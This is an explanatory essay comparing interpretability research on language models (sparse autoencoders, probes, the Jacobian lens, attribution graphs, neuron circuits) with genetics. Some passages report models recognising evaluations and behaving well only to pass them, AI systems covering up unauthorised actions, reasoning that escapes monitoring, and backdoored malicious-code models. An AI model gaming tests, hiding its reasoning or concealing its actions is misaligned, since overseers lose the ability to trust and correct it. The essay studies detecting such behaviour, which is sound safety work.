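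The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Training sets the weights so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. The score is a weighted sum of activations, much as a polygenic score is a weighted sum of variant counts, and it likewise makes a prediction without identifying the causes. The rival method also used a weighted sum, but of only 1 to 50 SAE features. The researchers expected that using a small number of meaningful features would avoid fitting accidental patterns in the training data and therefore work better on new prompts.

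The linear probe instead did better than the SAE features on the new prompts. Performance here is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. The linear probe scored more than 0.999 on the new prompts. Single SAE features could not fit even the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

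Another test showed that the SAE was losing information that a detector needs on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, the probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones. On the new prompts, the probe went from misordering fewer than one pair in 1,000 to misordering about one in 20.

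The result has several possible causes. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to detect it. Or the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. They also credited SAEs with finding a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this flaw also helped the linear probe, so the comparison may have been slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws.

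The DeepMind team said they would not have changed direction because of this one task alone. They were more concerned that other researchers had found few cases where SAEs clearly beat simpler methods. They decided to work less on improving SAEs but kept using them to investigate puzzling behaviour.

### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their whole team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to become useful, so they couldn't judge their progress by how far the error fell.

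Nanda's team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that they can work on today. For example, they might try to predict which change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. They try the simplest methods first, including just asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after two weeks they aim to stop and look for a proxy task that would test what they have found. The team also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that catches only a model thinking "I should lie now" could pass a test but miss more careful deception.

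Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented being in a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

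This changed what the tests showed about the model, even though the researchers understood very little of how it worked. They got the direction by comparing the model's activations on just two prompts, and it worked better than SAE features. The 8% is a rough estimate of how often the model would behave badly in a situation it treated as real. The real rate might be higher, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because changing the activations could itself cause bad behaviour.

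Some critics worry that judging research this way will prevent discoveries that take longer to become useful. Commenting on the DeepMind team's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly complains that researchers compare interpretability methods with methods that avoid their extra overhead by not looking inside the model. As a result, it argues, the methods that survive are those that win this comparison, whether or not they produce any understanding.

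Casgevy offers some support for both sides. Its developers had a clear medical goal and needed to understand only a small piece of the genome. But the editing tool they used, CRISPR, came out of decades of research into odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, which turned out to be part of a defence against viruses. A two-week limit on curiosity-driven research would have suited that work poorly. Nanda's team accepts that complete reverse-engineering might eventually succeed and calls it "one bet among several". Their advice is about what the next researcher should do, so it doesn't require everyone to abandon the larger goal.

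### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known supporter of full explanation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models are thinking at other levels of detail.

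One of the reasons Lindsey gives is that developers may soon learn less from reading what a model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Looking directly at activations is one way to make up for this.

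Anthropic also has more incidents to explain. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey describes these as natural questions for interpretability.

These reasons don't show that returns to full explanation have fallen. A research team may move people to a new project because the old one is slowing down or because the new one has become more valuable. Unmonitored reasoning and real incidents make the new work more valuable, so they would justify the move even if each month of work on full explanation yielded as much as before.

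The DeepMind team's reasons are better evidence of poor returns. Nanda and his colleagues said they had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, their own and other people's. They noted that SAEs still left significant errors that showed no signs of going away, and that nobody had found a way to make readable networks efficient enough for leading models. They also saw new opportunities because recent models behave in ways that are much more interesting to study. But returns may have been low from the start rather than falling, and researchers might not have noticed while they were measuring reconstruction error.

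The two teams also have similar reasons to want quick results, because both belong to companies that regularly have to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Their announcements are therefore not independent judgments of what is possible.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, is an example of interpretability at a coarser level. It lists words for the concepts a model is representing at a given moment, without identifying the parts that perform a computation. Some of these concepts never appear in the model's output.

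For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them, and after the last layer the model converts them into a score for each possible next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to translate the numbers from an earlier layer into words. The researchers first calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at that layer would affect its final values, both at the same token and at later ones. The answer is a table of slopes called a Jacobian. They calculate it at many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

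J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer. To read a particular h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual final step:

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Norm rescales the numbers, W converts them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into percentages. The highest-scoring tokens are those that h tends to make the model output, now or later.

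Averaging across texts separates a model's general tendency to talk about something from an effect specific to one text. Suppose one pattern of activation raises the score for "bridge" by 0.5 in every text, while another raises it by 5 in one text out of 100 and has no effect in the rest. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.05, so the lens links "bridge" mainly to the first pattern, even though the second had a much larger effect in one text.

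When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it just counted. The lens also showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. When the researchers suppressed the patterns that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so these patterns seem to do more than prepare the model to speak. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) and Nanda wrote outside commentaries on the work, and Nanda reported replicating some of the findings on an open model.

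The method is useful for safety checks because researchers don't have to guess what they will find. In a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some tests of alignment it showed "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing these patterns sometimes brought out hidden malicious behaviour. The earlier tests of Sonnet 4.5 had a similar result, but they relied on a direction that researchers had set out to find.

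The lens replaces all the later layers with one table of averages, so it can detect the concept of deception in a model without showing how it arose. It misses most of a model's features. In its basic form it can only identify concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to particular positions in the text that distort the average. They sorted activations into groups, then calculated a separate Jacobian and learned a weight for each group, which mostly meant discarding the bad groups. In their preliminary tests, the improved lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

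In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in whole sentences and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested even though it had not said so. The team checked these cases with other methods, which is important because a fluent description can be wrong. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the model writing the descriptions may invent the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which words.

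Ball thinks biologists looked for too many causes in genes and not enough in networks, cells and tissues. The Jacobian lens is based on a similar assumption, that researchers can learn something important about a model without tracing each part. But biologists can check a claim about a tissue against its cells, while researchers using the lens often have no detailed account of the same computation to check their findings against.

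### Finding one target or ruling out every danger

The successes with *PCSK9* and *BCL11A* may be a poor guide to AI safety. A drug company needs one good target and can ignore thousands of other genes that affect the same disease, but someone who wants to show that a model is safe has to be confident that they haven't missed any dangerous behaviour.

Even with good tools, a method is much less likely to find all of a model's dangerous behaviours than to find at least one. Suppose a model has 20 dangerous behaviours and a method has the same chance, c, of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − c)²⁰, while the chance of finding all of them is c²⁰.

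| Chance of finding each danger | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9999% | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 12% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 82% |

So a method that is very good at showing a model is unsafe may be almost useless for showing it is safe. Real dangers also may not be independent, and a method with a blind spot that covers all 20 dangers will find none of them.

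Nanda largely accepts this objection. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he doesn't see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises him as saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". If Nanda is right, full explanation can't provide a guarantee either, so the lack of a guarantee is no reason to prefer full explanation over usefulness.

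Pragmatists answer that people can reduce risk a lot without a guarantee. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post expected nothing to "solve" alignment but thought many partial measures could still make a major difference. Suppose reading a model's output misses 20% of dangerous actions, and a monitor of its activations also misses 20%. If their failures are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous actions get past both. If the monitor misses half of what the first check missed, 10% do. Either way, the second check helps, and researchers can estimate how much by testing both on the same cases.

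Medicine relies on partial measures too. Drug companies often don't know everything a drug does in the body, so they test it on people and keep watching for side effects after it goes on sale. If a side effect affects a fraction r of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, so researchers need to test about 30,000 patients without seeing a case to be reasonably confident that a side effect is rarer than 1 in 10,000. AI developers can run millions of tests, which should let them rule out much rarer problems.

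But a drug can't recognise that it is in a trial, whereas Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its tests, and running more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the 8%. Partial knowledge of a model's internals seems most valuable here, because it can help make ordinary tests informative again. This works only if researchers can find the signs that a model has recognised a test. They could find them in Sonnet 4.5, but a future model might represent this recognition in a form that neither a simple direction nor the Jacobian lens picks up.

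## How many parts of a network share the work of one behaviour

The three views lead to different expectations about how many parts of a network produce a behaviour. A behaviour produced mostly by a few parts can be explained briefly, even in a model with billions of weights. If thousands of parts contribute, as thousands of genetic variants do to height, each extra page of explanation will add less than the last. The number also matters to pragmatists, because they need to know how many parts to change to repair a behaviour.

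### Three ways of counting

Published counts range from a few dozen parts to tens of millions, largely because researchers count different things. Ameisen and colleagues give three counts for one small 18-layer model that Anthropic uses for research. The "features" here belong to a stand-in they trained to imitate the model's neurons.

| What researchers count | In the 18-layer model | Closest match in genetics |
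|---|---|---|
| Parts active on one prompt | About 88 features per token | Variants that one person carries |
| Parts involved in one behaviour across many prompts | 2,931 features for adding two-digit numbers | Variants that affect one trait in a population |
| Parts in the whole model | 10 million features | All the variants in the human genome |

A trait is polygenic if many variants affect it across a population, so the closest equivalent in a network is the number of parts that matter for one behaviour across many prompts. By that measure, adding two-digit numbers looks fairly polygenic. But the 2,931 features are the ones prominent on addition problems, and some may have little effect on the answer.

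An explanation of one prompt can be short even if the behaviour as a whole depends on thousands of parts, because the model uses only about 88 features per token, and many of those have nothing to do with addition. Far more parts contribute to one person's height. If the counted version of each of the 12,111 known height variants had a frequency of 30%, a person would have a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of carrying at least one copy of any given variant, so about 6,200 of them would contribute to that person's height.

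This makes it easy to underestimate how much work remains. Suppose a behaviour uses 3,000 features and each prompt activates a random 100 of them. After n prompts, a researcher has seen a share of

1 − (1 − 100/3,000)ⁿ

which is 3% after one prompt, 29% after ten and 97% after a hundred. Real features are not equally common, so the rare ones would take much longer to turn up.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with a very simple behaviour. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also seemed to become narrower as the researchers trained longer lists of features. A longer list can split one part into several, so some of the parts in a count like 2,931 may come from the tool.

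### How long the list of features has to be

In 2024, researchers were still unsure whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on large models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

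Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts needed longer lists. If the length needed is inversely proportional to how often a concept appears, a concept ten times rarer needs a list ten times as long. This pattern would be expected if models have a long tail of rarely used skills, as Michaud and colleagues proposed.

About 65% of the features in the longest list were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the shortest list. That leaves about 12 million working features, although a few of the dead ones may represent extremely rare concepts. If there are a billion concepts, as Amodei guessed, counting only the working features lowers the share covered from about 3% to about 1%.

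OpenAI soon reduced this waste. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead. To see how much the SAE missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

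The same SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance by an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting every activation in the layer to zero. Zeroing the layer damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The comparison with computing power is more informative, and it shows that replacing a single layer causes a large loss.

The researchers also fitted a formula for how the error falls as the list gets longer. For an SAE with 128 active features per token, it works out as

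error ≈ 2.14 n^(−0.22) + 0.18

where n is the number of features and the error is the share of variance that the SAE misses.

| Features | Error that a longer list would reduce | Error that remains at any length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 16 million | 5% | 18% | 23% |
| 256 million | 3% | 18% | 21% |

Halving the first kind of error takes about 23 times as many features, and adding features doesn't reduce the second kind at all. Doubling the number of active features reduces the second kind by only about 6%. The formula fitted much better with this fixed error than without it, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that some of the activations might be noise or have a structure that SAEs can't represent.

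Larger models in the GPT-4 family were also harder to describe: they needed longer lists to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the lists grew. Ameisen and colleagues' stand-ins show a similar difference. The stand-in for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5% with 10 million features, while the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7% even with 30 million.

### The "dark matter" that did not shrink

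Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out what SAEs were missing. They studied SAEs of many sizes that other researchers had trained on open models from Google and Meta. For each activation x with reconstruction x̂, they split the error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

B is a fixed matrix that predicts as much of the error as possible from the activation, x. The predictable part, Bx, is the "linear" error, and the remainder, r, is the "nonlinear" error. If an SAE has just not learned some features yet, a linear formula should be able to predict much of what it leaves out, because features are directions in the activations.

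About half of the error was linear, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The linear error shrank as the SAEs' lists of features grew longer. In the models' middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across SAEs with the same number of active features, even when their sizes differed by several orders of magnitude. In other layers it seemed to fall somewhat, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

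To check that the two parts of the error differ, the researchers trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear error did modestly worse, missing 59% of the variance compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Each part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error was not harmless noise.

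By running larger studies, geneticists could gradually identify the weak variants behind much of the missing heritability. The linear error may similarly shrink as researchers find more features. But the nonlinear error may not consist of undiscovered features at all, in which case adding more features to the list would never account for it.

Other methods might still reduce the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues used a better procedure for choosing which features should be active, the total error fell by 3–5% but the nonlinear error barely changed. SAEs trained on the components that feed into a layer did better, and could predict 4–14% of that layer's nonlinear error. The researchers concluded that SAEs could be improved in ways other than making them bigger.

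### Following one prompt through its graph

Attribution graphs narrow the question to a single output. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly completed with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these activated features for saying "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics", the features for saying "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted.

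The published diagram is much simpler than the graph behind it. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them by hand because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. They had also pruned the graph. For another acronym, they showed what happens when they prune the same graph more or less heavily:

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs accounted for | Gain per added node, in percentage points |
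|---|---|---|
| 27 | 58% | 2.1 |
| 55 | 70% | 0.43 |
| 137 | 83% | 0.16 |
| 236 | 87% | 0.04 |

The 55-node version uses their standard setting, which usually removes about 90% of nodes, so the full graph probably had around 550.

Returns diminish here partly by design, since pruning keeps the most influential nodes. How quickly they diminish is more informative. As the number of nodes grew 8.7-fold, the share unaccounted for fell from 42% to 13%. In the formula for a long tail, K^−α, this gives

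α = ln(42/13) / ln(236/27) ≈ 0.54

so halving the remainder takes about 3.6 times as many nodes. The estimate based on Pythia's scaling law was 4,200 times as many. This is one graph for one easy prompt, and the trend can't continue down to zero because some of the remainder comes from error nodes, which no amount of extra detail will explain. Still, it suggests that a few dozen parts can do most of the work on a single prompt, even if the model as a whole has a very long tail.

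Error nodes can account for a large share of a graph. In one that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started at error nodes. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports an average of 53% for simplified versions of two graphs about capital cities. Errors can also hide what an investigator wants to see. When Ameisen and colleagues examined a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

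Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They made this subjective judgment in March 2025, before the method covered attention, so the rate may be higher now. They also warned that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and called the "massive complexity" behind simple responses their most consistent finding.

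When the method works, a trained reader can usually get the overall picture for one prompt in one or two hours. If a behaviour takes a hundred prompts to cover, as in the example with 3,000 features, the reader needs at least a hundred hours.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

More recent work avoids reconstruction errors by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues, whose work came out of the AI research lab Transluce, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, for example by continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

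faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, and m_none is the gap when every neuron is set to its average value. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, or fewer than one in 2,000, were enough for a faithfulness close to 1.

This is much closer to a short explanation than to the genetics of height, but the measure leaves a lot out. Setting the other neurons to their averages preserves anything they do in the same way for every test sentence, such as helping the model recognise that it is reading English. So the 200 neurons explain how the model chooses between "is" and "are", not its whole ability to write a sentence. Heritability has the same limitation, because it concerns only differences between people. inneratom-ai counted far more neurons, 286,000 per token in the largest Gemma 3 model,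 partly because its count covers everything that affects the model's predictions.

Two hundred neurons can also have many connections. Arora and colleagues started with a pool of 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead of neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%.

The number of neurons involved also depends heavily on where researchers measure them. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer parts when they recorded each neuron's own activation than when they recorded a layer's output, which mixes the neurons together. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) similarly found that coarser methods had marked components as important even though many of the neurons inside them were irrelevant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* shows that training a model so that most of its weights are zero also makes its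 circuits smaller.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on a version of Llama trained for conversation. They kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five answers, except 12 they excluded by hand, which left 257 neurons. A lower threshold would have left more, just as the number of known height variants grew when studies became large enough to detect weaker effects.

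The researchers picked out 23 of the 257 neurons that had especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's answer in the expected way for every group except "state". The groups matched those Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with a different method, which is good evidence that they are not just artefacts of one tool. But the other 234 neurons also passed the threshold, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system that groups and describes neurons automatically.

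### Are there core parts and peripheral ones?

Some parts of a network are far more influential than others. Arora and colleagues found one neuron in the "say a capital" group that could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state (from Austin to Texas, for example) on most of 50 similar questions. By comparison, the average known genetic variant linked to height explains about one part in 30,000 of the variation in height.

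In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched several language models for the small set of connected parts that best reproduces each model's full output. A small set, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce a model's predictions for the most likely next tokens. Reproducing those predictions may therefore take far fewer parts than reproducing the full output.

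But a network needs more than a few influential parts to be omnigenic. In the omnigenic model, peripheral genes supply most of the heritability but act only through core genes. None of these studies has shown either pattern in a language model, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite. In the acronym graph, 27 nodes accounted for more than half of the important inputs, so the weaker nodes did not outweigh the stronger ones. Influence also doesn't have to pass through a core. In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features promoted "Austin" directly as well as through "Texas", and Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes like this on almost every prompt.

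The features that Lindsey and colleagues call "boring" are the best candidates for peripheral parts. On an addition problem, many features indicate only that the prompt involves numbers, and many others make the model more likely to answer with a number. The model needs these features, but they don't determine which number it gives, so unlike peripheral genes, they wouldn't explain much of the variation.

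A feature's importance also changes with the prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about the state's laws and government. It helps produce "Austin" because of its connection to Texas. Its connection to law is irrelevant there, but might be essential on another prompt. To identify a core for a whole behaviour, researchers would have to measure each part's effect across many prompts and separate its direct influence on the output from its influence through other parts. They can do this much more easily than geneticists can.

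The result might still depend on the tool. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its computation using two kinds of stand-in for the model. The first, which has separate features for every layer, showed a seven-step chain in which features for Copenhagen activated more features for Copenhagen. The second, which lets a feature affect all later layers directly, reduced the whole chain to features in the first layer. A feature could therefore look peripheral in one stand-in's graph and part of the core in the other's.

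## Whether the parts are real units with stable roles

Counting a model's parts is of little use if a different tool would find different parts, or if each part's role changes from one prompt to the next. Geneticists have had both problems with the gene, which they have redefined several times in little more than a century.

### How the gene lost its edges

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever parents pass on, without saying what it was made of. Geneticists came to picture genes as beads on a string. Each bead was thought to be the unit that affects a trait, the unit that mutates and the smallest piece that chromosomes can exchange. In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer studied a virus that infects bacteria and showed that these were different units. Mutation and exchange could both involve pieces of DNA far smaller than the stretch needed for one function.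 The size of a "gene" therefore depended on which test a geneticist used, and Benzer gave each unit its own name.

Later discoveries also made it harder to say what counts as a unit of function. In 1977, two teams found that cells cut pieces out of a gene's RNA copy and join the rest. Cells can often join the remaining pieces in several ways, so one gene can produce several proteins. The fruit fly gene *Dscam1* could in principle produce 38,016, more than twice the number of genes in the fly. Some genes overlap, and many make RNA that never becomes protein. In 2007, Mark Gerstein and colleagues suggested defining a gene as a set of DNA sequences that encode a coherent group of products, but biologists must still decide which products belong together.

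The loose definition of a gene did not delay treatments based on *PCSK9* and *BCL11A*, but it matters to anyone who wants a complete list of genes.

### The dispute over the 80%

In September 2012, ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it gave a reproducible signal in at least one type of cell, such as being copied into RNA or having a protein attached.

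Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 that ENCODE had confused activity with function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. By their definition, DNA is functional if natural selection has preserved it for what it does. The two definitions give very different totals:

| What counts as functional | Share of the human genome |
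|---|---|
| Any reproducible biochemical signal | 80% |
| Open to proteins, or bound by a transcription factor | 19% |
| Preserved by natural selection, by a 2014 estimate | 8% |
| Codes for protein | About 1% |

An older argument from population genetics supports the critics. A child has roughly 70 new mutations. If 80% of the genome mattered and a tenth of the mutations there were harmful, children would have 5.6 new harmful mutations on average, and only e^−5.6, or 0.4%, of children would have none, compared with 57% if 8% of the genome mattered. At 80%, selection could hardly remove harmful mutations as fast as they arose.

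The evolutionary definition of function has gaps too, because it can miss DNA that became useful only recently. In 2014, members of ENCODE accepted that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence identify different parts of the genome as functional, and that no one kind of evidence is enough alone. Interpretability researchers face similar choices about features. A feature's boundaries depend on the tool used to find it, and it is easier to see when a feature is active than what the model uses it for.

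### Splitting and absorption

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) choose how many features it will have, and this choice changes what the features are. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a small language model that had learned to recognise base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An SAE with 512 features had a single feature for base64. An SAE with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers understood the third only after they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

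This is feature splitting, and it is fairly harmless. Together, the narrower features cover the same cases as the broad one, and here they revealed a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

Absorption is more troublesome, because a feature that seems easy to understand can be silent on some of the words it should respond to. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B in which one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but silent on "short", which had its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature contained about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature usually was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing that component left the "short" feature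 with little effect on how the model spelled the word.

The SAE's training encourages this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that "short" needs one unit of each. The loss charges λ for each unit of activation:

two separate features: λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

one combined feature: λ√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41λ

Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty, which leaves "starts with S" inactive. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which a broad feature was active on 25% of inputs and a narrow one on 5%, always together with the broad one. The SAE's version of the broad feature was inactive whenever the narrow one was active, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have detected.

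They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. An inspector who relied on a feature for deception could therefore miss particular kinds of deception without any warning. But a simple linear probe could still read the first letter of "short" from the model's activations, so at least some of the exceptions to a feature come from the SAE rather than the model.

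### The same data, a different list

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a "seed". If SAEs found the features a model really uses, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and paired up their features one to one. They counted two paired features as the same if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions, which detect the feature, and between their decoder directions, which reconstruct it. This threshold is generous, because it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, and random directions in such a large space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

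Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good explanations, so a feature can make sense to a person and still depend on the seed.

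The overlap was higher for an older type of SAE and after longer training, but lower for SAEs with longer lists of features. The last result is evidence against the idea that a longer list would reveal a model's true features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a full list of what the model uses.

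Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead. They compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE designed for 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A team that measured only reconstruction would have seen its explanatory return level off while most of the features were still changing.

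### The case against canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a list of true features would have to be canonical, by which they mean unique, complete and atomic. A set of units is atomic if none of them can be broken down further.

Researchers tested whether smaller sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were complete by moving features into them from larger ones. If a transferred feature improved the reconstruction, it captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". So the extra features in a larger SAE aren't all finer versions of those in a smaller one.

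"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features can be broken into smaller parts by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of a large one. The second SAE described each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four from a list of 2,304. The "Albert Einstein" feature, for example, became a mixture that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These mixtures captured only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the original features weren't simply sums of broader ones.

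A model of coloured shapes explains why longer lists of features produce compounds such as "blue square". Six features can describe every combination of three colours and three shapes, with two active at a time. Nine compound features can do it with only one active at a time, and an SAE's training rewards having fewer active features. With ten colours and ten shapes, the short list has 20 entries and the long one has 100, so a researcher who counted the long list would find five times as many parts in the same network.

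Leask and colleagues left open whether canonical units exist and advised researchers to choose the size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to suit the task. Biologists use the word "gene" in much the same way, choosing a definition to suit their work. This approach suits someone who wants to fix one behaviour, but it means that a list of units may never be complete.

### One structure at several resolutions

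Different SAEs might describe the same structure in different amounts of detail, just as a map of a country and a map of one of its cities share few labels but don't disagree. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most precise version of this defence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few atomic features, then work out what SAEs should find.

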